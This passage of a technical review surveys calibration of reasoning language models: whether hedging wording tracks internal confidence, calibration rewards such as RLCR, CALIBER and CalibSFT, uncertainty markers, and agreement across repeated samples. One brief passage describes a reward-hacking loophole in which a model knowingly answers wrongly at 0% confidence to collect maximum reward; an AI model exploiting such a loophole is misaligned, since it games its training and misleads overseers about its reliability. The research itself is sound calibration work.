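A match of 0.78 does not show that a model adjusts its wording to its confidence, because a model can score well without doing so. If its internal confidence were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 and every step had a decisiveness of 0.7, the match would be 0.90. The choice of 8 as the divisor for the token score also affects the result.

Rank correlations avoid both problems. Across individual steps, decisiveness correlated at 0.445 with the token score, 0.210 with the hidden-state score and 0.163 with the continuations. The wording follows the model's next-token probabilities to some extent, but it is a weak indicator of whether the model would take the same step again.

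The wording also did not become hesitant enough on hard questions. The DeepSeek model was right on 63% of the AIME problems, with a decisiveness of 0.83. On Humanity's Last Exam it was right 6% of the time, but its decisiveness fell only to 0.68.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On SuperGPQA, the changes were:

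| Base model | Decisiveness | Token score | Match with token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.797 → 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.854 → 0.682 |

The fine-tuned models wrote with far more hesitation and self-correction, while their internal confidence changed much less. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training made the models less faithful, but it didn't necessarily make them more misleading. If a model's internal confidence is too high, hesitant wording can be unfaithful to it and still give the reader a better idea of how often the model is right.

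Prompting the models to express their confidence faithfully made their answers somewhat more accurate but barely changed the match. The same kind of prompt had worked on models without reasoning in earlier research.

### A reward for honest confidence

Training can address correctness directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards pays the same for a right answer whatever confidence the model states, and a wrong answer at 95% costs no more than one at 20%. A simple remedy is to add the reward

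$$-(c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $c$, and the first is highest, at zero, when $c = p$. The model therefore does best on average by stating the true probability. With $p = 0.7$, it averages −0.21 for stating 70%, −0.25 for 50% and −0.30 for 100%.

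The reward needs to square the difference between confidence and correctness. With the plain difference, $-|c-y|$, a model that is right 70% of the time would average −0.42 for stating 70% confidence but −0.30 for stating 100%, so training would push every confidence above 50% towards 100%.

The squared reward has a loophole of its own. A model could give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and collect the maximum. Damani, Puri and colleagues closed it in 2025, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which started much of the current research on calibrating reasoning models through reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR, adds the usual reward for a right answer, which gives $y - (c-y)^2$ in Wang and colleagues' notation, with $y$ for correctness. The average is now

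$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

For any given $p$, the model still does best by stating its confidence honestly, and it also gains by answering correctly more often, which raises $p$.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward formula, written as $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%), but expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 36% for every answer would also have given almost perfect calibration, but the Brier score would have been about 0.23. The trained model must therefore have learned to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

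Guo and colleagues also looked at the hidden states from which the model writes its confidence. Before training, these states mostly produced high confidence scores, whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, many wrong answers received low scores, although most of the model's internal representations were unchanged. Guo and colleagues infer that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability and learned to report it, which fits the earlier findings from probes.

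### Separate targets before and after thinking

*CALIBER*, published by researchers at Cohere in June 2026, trains a model to state its confidence twice, before thinking and after answering. Only the second number can take the trace and answer into account, so the training uses a different target for each. With $N$ runs on the same question, of which run $j$ has outcome $y_j$, the targets for run $i$ are

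$$t^{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j, \qquad t_i^{\text{after}} = y_i$$

If six of eight runs are right, the target for the model's stated confidence before thinking is 0.75 in all eight. The target after thinking is 1 in the six right runs and 0 in the two wrong ones. The model earns reward for a right answer and loses reward based on the squared distance between its stated confidence and each target.

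Training on all the rewards at once failed. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between runs on the same question, and the reward for the first number varied so little between runs that the other rewards outweighed it. The researchers solved this by initially training only the first number, for 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 in a 30-billion-parameter one.

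Both models were trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table compares three rewards, and each entry gives ECE, then AUROC. For CALIBER, the table uses the confidence stated after thinking.

| Model and test set | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 |
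| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.789 / 0.627 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.942 / 0.506 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

In most of these tests, rewarding only right answers left stated confidence almost useless for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. Both calibration rewards restored much of its usefulness, including on kinds of question the models hadn't trained on. The loss of accuracy on mathematics was small, with CALIBER scoring 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points below the model trained for correctness alone.

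CALIBER's advantage over RLCR is mainly in calibration. Its AUROC is clearly higher in only three of the eight tests: mathematics for the smaller model, and GPQA and TriviaQA for the larger one. Transfer was also limited on SimpleQA, where the 30-billion-parameter model was right 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.399. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged roughly 45%.

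A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In one of the comparison methods, a simplified version of CoCA, the model states its confidence only before the answer. On mathematics, the larger model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, practically the same as CALIBER's. Its AUROC was 0.508, so it had learned little more than its average success rate.

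The researchers swapped the targets to test whether matching them matters. Swapping raised ECE in all six tests outside mathematics, for example from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger model on TriviaQA. On mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with the swap.

The swap lowered AUROC on mathematics only from 0.806 to 0.790 for the smaller model and from 0.797 to 0.739 for the larger one. This is surprising because a model trained to state the question's overall success rate after thinking is not rewarded for distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Much of these models' stated confidence is therefore probably a judgement of how hard the question is. The trace does add some information about whether the answer is right. Outside mathematics, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the two statements when its answer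 was right, and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

### Old habits limit the training

A model can learn only from the confidence values it produces. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training, and fewer than 5% of each model's responses stated a confidence below 50%. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

Their explanation comes from the formula for the training update. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The pressure on the model to state $c_i$ more often is

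$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99% of its runs and 30% in the remaining 1%. The honest value, 30%, gets a much better reward than 95% (−0.21 against about −0.63), but the training pressure towards it is only 0.004. The pressure would be about 25 times as strong if the model stated each value half the time. In practice the problem is worse, because 92% of groups of eight runs would include no run that states the honest value.

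Qwen3-8B still used only a few confidence values after Wang and colleagues trained it with RLCR. On MinervaMath, a harder set of mathematics questions, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on MATH500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model samples 50 responses to each training question, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question with a 70% success rate, right responses get a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35, which still average 0.70. They select equal numbers of responses for each target value so that the training data covers the whole confidence scale. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong responses, but it learns reasoning only from right ones.

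The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of other kinds. All the training questions were mathematical.

| Training | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Other, ECE | Other, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
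| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR alone raised AUROC on mathematics by about 0.10, so the old habit hinders learning but doesn't prevent it. CalibSFT also helped when Wang and colleagues combined it with four other training methods, and average accuracy rose slightly.

Outside mathematics, the gains were again larger in calibration than in ranking. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but made the ranking worse. CalibSFT followed by RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.713, only 0.056 above the untrained model, and the best of the other combinations reached 0.739. The CALIBER results show larger transfer gains in ranking, but mostly over models whose confidence had been close to useless. Correctness-only training did not do similar damage to Qwen3-8B's confidence, since AUROC barely changed, so the damage probably depends on the model and the training method.

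### Marking doubt during the reasoning

A confidence score given at the end comes too late to change the answer, so Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write `<uncertain>` whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A program can respond to this marker by looking up evidence before the model finishes.

The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and $7p - 2$ without it, so including the marker gives a higher average reward when $p$ is below about 57%. The reward thus sets a threshold for expressing doubt, much like the one in the rival interpretation of Kumaran's results, except that here the developers choose it.

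Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that had a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

Guo and colleagues then added a probe that reads the hidden states around the first marker and decides whether to look up evidence. On their development questions, this system looked up evidence for 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. Of all the answers it looked up evidence for, 83% were wrong. On the six test sets, about 71% of the trained model's answers were wrong. If the development questions were equally hard, looking up evidence for every answer would have given 71% instead of 83%, so the system was less selective than the 83% suggests.

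## What do repeated samples show that a single trace does not?

Even a well-trained confidence statement comes from the same single trace as the answer it describes. The direct way to find out where other traces would have led is to run the model again on the same question and measure how often the answers agree.

### From several traces to one number

A program sends the model the same question several times, with random sampling on and no earlier runs in its context. It then extracts the final answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and divides the size of the largest group by the number of runs.

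Grouping sampled answers is easy when they are multiple-choice letters but harder when they are free text. For factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model judge whether two answers matched, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one. Grouping too strictly makes correct answers seem to disagree, while grouping too loosely hides real disagreements.

*TrAC* (2026) distinguishes the share of runs that give the most common answer from the share that give the answer the user received. In the earlier example, seven runs answered Jupiter and three answered Saturn. If the user's own run was one of the three, the first share is 0.7, but only 0.3 of the runs support the answer the user received. The share for the most common answer is therefore a sensible confidence score only when the system returns that answer.

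### How many runs does it take?

On the invented question from earlier, 60% of the model's traces end in A, 30% in B and 10% in C. An exact measurement would give 0.60 for A.

| Runs | Possible scores | Average score | Chance that all runs agree | Tokens, at 10,000 per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.73 | 46% | 20,000 |
| 5 | multiples of 0.2 | 0.66 | 8% | 50,000 |
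| 10 | multiples of 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.6% | 100,000 |

The averages are too high because the program picks the largest group after the runs finish, and luck helps decide which group is largest. With two runs, both agree almost half the time, which makes the model look certain. Even with ten, the share of runs ending in A has a standard deviation of 0.15, so we can't reliably distinguish a reading of 0.7 from 0.6. Halving that standard deviation would take 40 runs, or 400,000 tokens for one question.

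Traces vary a lot in length. On MathVista, ten runs of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking used about 14,000 tokens for an answer one or two tokens long. Welch and colleagues point out that the runs are independent and can be processed in parallel, so the user needn't wait ten times as long, although they still use ten times as many tokens as a single run.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tries to spread the computation for repeated sampling over many questions. It records only whether another run matches the first answer. One such comparison provides little information about a single question, but thousands of them can train a score that predicts agreement with less computation. The paper warns that agreement is not itself a probability of being correct, though higher agreement went with higher accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

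### Errors that every trace repeats

Comparing repeated samples can expose an error only if the samples disagree. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. As models grew, these errors stayed as common or became more common, while other errors became much rarer. According to Althoubi's summary of the results, a score based on the entropy of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between runs and 0.46 for errors that didn't. We should expect a result below 0.5, because a wrong answer repeated in every run looks safer than a right answer that a few runs missed.

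Repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer, and this can be very common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* used 50 runs per question on the science questions of GPQA. GPT-4.1 had an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. Neither is a reasoning model. The 53 people who ran the tests wrote their own prompts, but a smaller rerun with one fixed prompt gave similar results.

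Some of that agreement was unrelated to the questions' content. Althoubi reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the answer options were shuffled. A model biased towards option B can choose it in every sample, even when it has no knowledge relevant to the question. Shuffling the options between runs and grouping answers by content instead of letter should reveal this bias without requiring more runs.

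Another remedy is to use a second model. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that self-consistent errors often differ between models, and improved detection of them by adding a second model's hidden states. This helps only where the models' mistakes are independent. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models gave the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

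Reasoning makes errors more repetitive. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B eight times per question with thinking on and off, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Thinking raised this probability in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The increase also held on questions where both modes made at least two errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions. This restriction matters because thinking mode makes fewer mistakes, so its remaining errors could come from different questions.

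Thinking also reduces errors. The share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement between runs became a modestly worse confidence score overall. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four sets combined. The larger model showed similar losses, but the direction of the change varied by dataset.

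Lucky guesses also limit how well any confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA's four-option questions. If it could answer some questions and guessed the rest at random, it could answer only 18%, and 53% of its right answers were luck. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates that no score could then have an AUROC above 0.735, so the 0.605 for agreement between samples is better than it looks.

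### Agreement in vision-language models

Welch and colleagues found that reasoning usually made agreement better at ranking answers. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answered directly, and for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with ten runs each. The last column shows the best result from any confidence score for the Instruct model.

| Dataset | Agreement, Instruct | Agreement, Thinking | Best score, Instruct |
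|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.767 | 0.473 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.455 | 0.479 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.502 | 0.525 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.223 | 0.735 |

Welch and colleagues found the same pattern when they prompted four chat models to reason. For every model, agreement improved on the first three datasets and got worse on the pet photographs.

The gains are partly due to a weak baseline. When a model answers at once, ten runs give only a rough estimate of its answer-token probability, since probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 will both usually produce ten identical answers. This probably explains the 0.107 on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where the same model's token probability was a much better guide. Agreement after reasoning was clearly better than the Instruct model's best score on MathVista, but no better on the other three datasets.

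The starting point may also explain why Althoubi found a small loss while Welch and colleagues found large gains. Even with thinking off, Qwen3 probably writes out its working on a mathematics problem, so its runs could already diverge.

Welch and colleagues don't explain the fall on the pet photographs. Perhaps recognising a breed depends on a single look at the image, so if the model misreads the shape of an ear, every trace may build on the same misreading. For the Thinking model, the yes/no check was a better guide on these photographs.

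Agreement between samples was also usually the best-calibrated signal when models wrote a chain of thought. Welch and colleagues compared sequence probability, the yes/no check and agreement across 16 combinations of chat model and dataset. Without a chain, sequence probability had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of the 16. With a prompted chain, agreement had the lowest in 13 and tied for lowest in another. Agreement also had the lowest ECE on all four of the Thinking model's datasets, which are not among the 16 combinations, at 0.08 to 0.28.

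The chain of thought lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16 combinations, but not always by reducing agreement among the runs. On MathVista, assuming Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was overconfident at every level of agreement, its mean agreement was 0.88 without a chain and 0.87 with one. The accuracy of its majority answer rose from 64.1% to 73.6%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement in ECE.

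With a chain, agreement had the lowest error of the three scores, but its ECE still ranged from 0.10 to 0.54. The worst case was Gemma3-4B on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where about 75% of the runs agreed on average but the majority answer was right only 20% of the time. When InternVL3-9B used a chain, its agreement was worse calibrated on every dataset than its sequence probability was without one. On MathVista, for example, the errors were 0.125 and 0.047.

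### Why agreement need not match accuracy

Suppose six of ten runs give the same answer. Whether 60% is the right confidence in that answer depends on how the model's errors are distributed. On some questions, 60% of runs are correct and the errors are scattered over many values, so the majority answer is almost always correct. On others, 60% of runs make the same mistake, so the majority answer is always wrong. A set with six questions of the first kind for every four of the second would look perfectly calibrated at 60% agreement.

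For pretrained models that answer in a word or a sentence, the match is closer than chance would predict, even when the model has fewer than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because pretraining removes any miscalibration the model could easily correct.

What counts as easy depends on when the model can tell where its text is heading. To make an answer $a$ less common, a model has to adjust its next-token probabilities from the first word onwards, according to how likely each continuation is to end in $a$. At position $i$ it needs to know

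$$g_i = P(\text{final answer is } a \mid x, r_{\le i})$$

where $x$ is the question and $r_{\le i}$ the text so far. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to these values would need only a small extra computation to make the correction. If the answer is one word, $g_0$ is practically the probability of that word, but before a page of algebra it is much harder to know. The model doesn't need to know the correct answer, only how often it would give each answer itself.

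They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with five Qwen2.5 models. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. Both prediction and calibration were poor in the runs with a chain of thought and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This supports the explanation, but it is a correlation over 15 points.

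The error can also run towards underconfidence, as it did for pretrained models using a chain of thought. On GSM8K, their most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a small lead, as in the first kind of question above. For such a question, a confidence of 0.6 would be a fair estimate of the chance that one more run will be right, but far too low for the chance that the majority answer is right. Instruction-tuned models were usually overconfident, but with a chain of thought they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct.

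Agreement among samples may therefore rank answers better than any other score and still misstate the probability that an answer is correct. Rescaling won't reliably fix this, because a correction fitted to an instruction-tuned model on GSM8K would raise the model's confidence and make it even more overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought breaks calibration, while Welch and colleagues found that it improved the calibration of agreement. The findings are compatible because they concern different models. A pretrained model's short answers are well calibrated, so a chain can only make calibration worse, whereas the chat models that Welch and colleagues used were already badly calibrated when they answered directly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found a similar gain in GPT-4.1 mini, a chat model. A step-by-step prompt reduced its ECE on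 GPQA from 0.30 to 0.22, mostly because the majority answer was right more often (58% of the time, up from 52%). Nakkiran and colleagues tested chains only on mathematics, with short worked solutions as examples, so their results may not carry over to the long traces of reasoning models.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested traces of up to 60,000 tokens. They compared two signals, agreement across samples and stated confidence, in gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The 17 tasks were mostly subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, along with GSM8K, GPQA and the AIME mathematics contest.

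Each run gave an answer and a stated confidence. Del and colleagues averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the majority answer, and combined it with agreement:

$$\text{combined} = \lambda \cdot \text{agreement} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{stated confidence}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

| Score and number of runs | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
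|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated, 2 runs | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, stated confidence did better than agreement between runs, however many runs were sampled. With two runs, agreement did better on only two of the 17 tasks, AIME and law. With eight, it also did slightly better on physics and engineering. In a comparison on gpt-oss-20b with token use held equal, agreement was much weaker after long reasoning than after short reasoning in mathematics, physics and psychology.

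Agreement between runs can be a weak signal of correctness. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.570 with two runs and only 0.597 with eight. Two runs can only agree or disagree, so an AUROC of 0.570 means that they agreed just 14 percentage points more often on right answers than on wrong ones, and the model must have repeated many of its mistakes.

Combining the two scores over two runs beat using either score alone over eight runs in all three fields. The formula shows why. If both runs agree and the model states 80% confidence, the combined score is 0.90. If they split and the model states 95%, it is 0.725. Answers on which the runs agreed therefore rank above those on which they split, unless the stated confidence for the split answer is more than 50 points higher. Within each group, stated confidence determines the order. This would also explain why the exact value of $\lambda$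 hardly mattered, as long as both scores had some weight.

Del and colleagues describe the improvement over a single stated confidence as up to 12 AUROC points on average. That figure comes from mathematics, where the average gain was 12.9 points, compared with 6.4 in each of the other two fields. They suggest that reasoning models do best in mathematics because so much of their training is mathematical. But the mathematics average gives equal weight to three tasks, including AIME, which has only 60 problems. The gain was 23.1 points on AIME, 9.0 on GSM8K and 6.8 on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. Without AIME, the average would be about 8 points, not far above the other fields. The AIME figures are also very uncertain, especially for gpt-oss-20b, whose AUROC for a single stated confidence had a standard deviation of 0.21.

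Further runs helped more in mathematics, even with AIME excluded. Going from two runs to eight added 3 to 5 points to the combined score on each of the three mathematics tasks, compared with an average of about 2 on other tasks. For most users, the second run is the one worth doing. Having the model reread and judge its trace in a separate pass was a poorer use of tokens, since the best of three such methods did about as well as asking for a confidence number with the answer.

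Althoubi found no such benefit from combining scores. A weighted combination of six signals, tuned on MATH-500, ranked answers no better than agreement alone on the other four datasets. The signals came from agreement, probes, token probabilities, trace length and hedging words, but did not include a percentage stated by the model. Stated confidence may add information that those signals lack, though the different models and question sets could also explain the different results.

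Del and colleagues measured only ranking. Their combined score averages two quantities that are each often miscalibrated, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

### Ten short answers or one long trace?

Repeated sampling uses many tokens mainly because each run includes a trace. Podolak and Verma instead sampled ten short answers without traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They compared these with one reasoned answer and its stated confidence, which together used a similar number of tokens.

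| Questions and method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, ten short answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Factual, one reasoned answer | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematical, ten short answers | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |
| Mathematical, one reasoned answer | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |

The paper scored the short answers by the entropy of the groups, not by the largest group's share of the runs. Entropy uses more information because it also depends on how the remaining runs are divided. If ten runs split 6-4 or 6-1-1-1-1, the largest share is 0.6 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first split and 1.77 bits for the second.

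On the factual questions, the difference of 0.05 is within the margin of error, so neither method was clearly better at picking out errors.

On mathematics, the short answers gave a clearly better confidence score, but the model solved only 25 of 100 problems with them, compared with 56 with a trace. A score that reliably identifies the 75 failures is useful for deciding which problems to send to a stronger system. It can't be transferred to the reasoned answers, because the model solves many of those 75 problems when it uses a trace.
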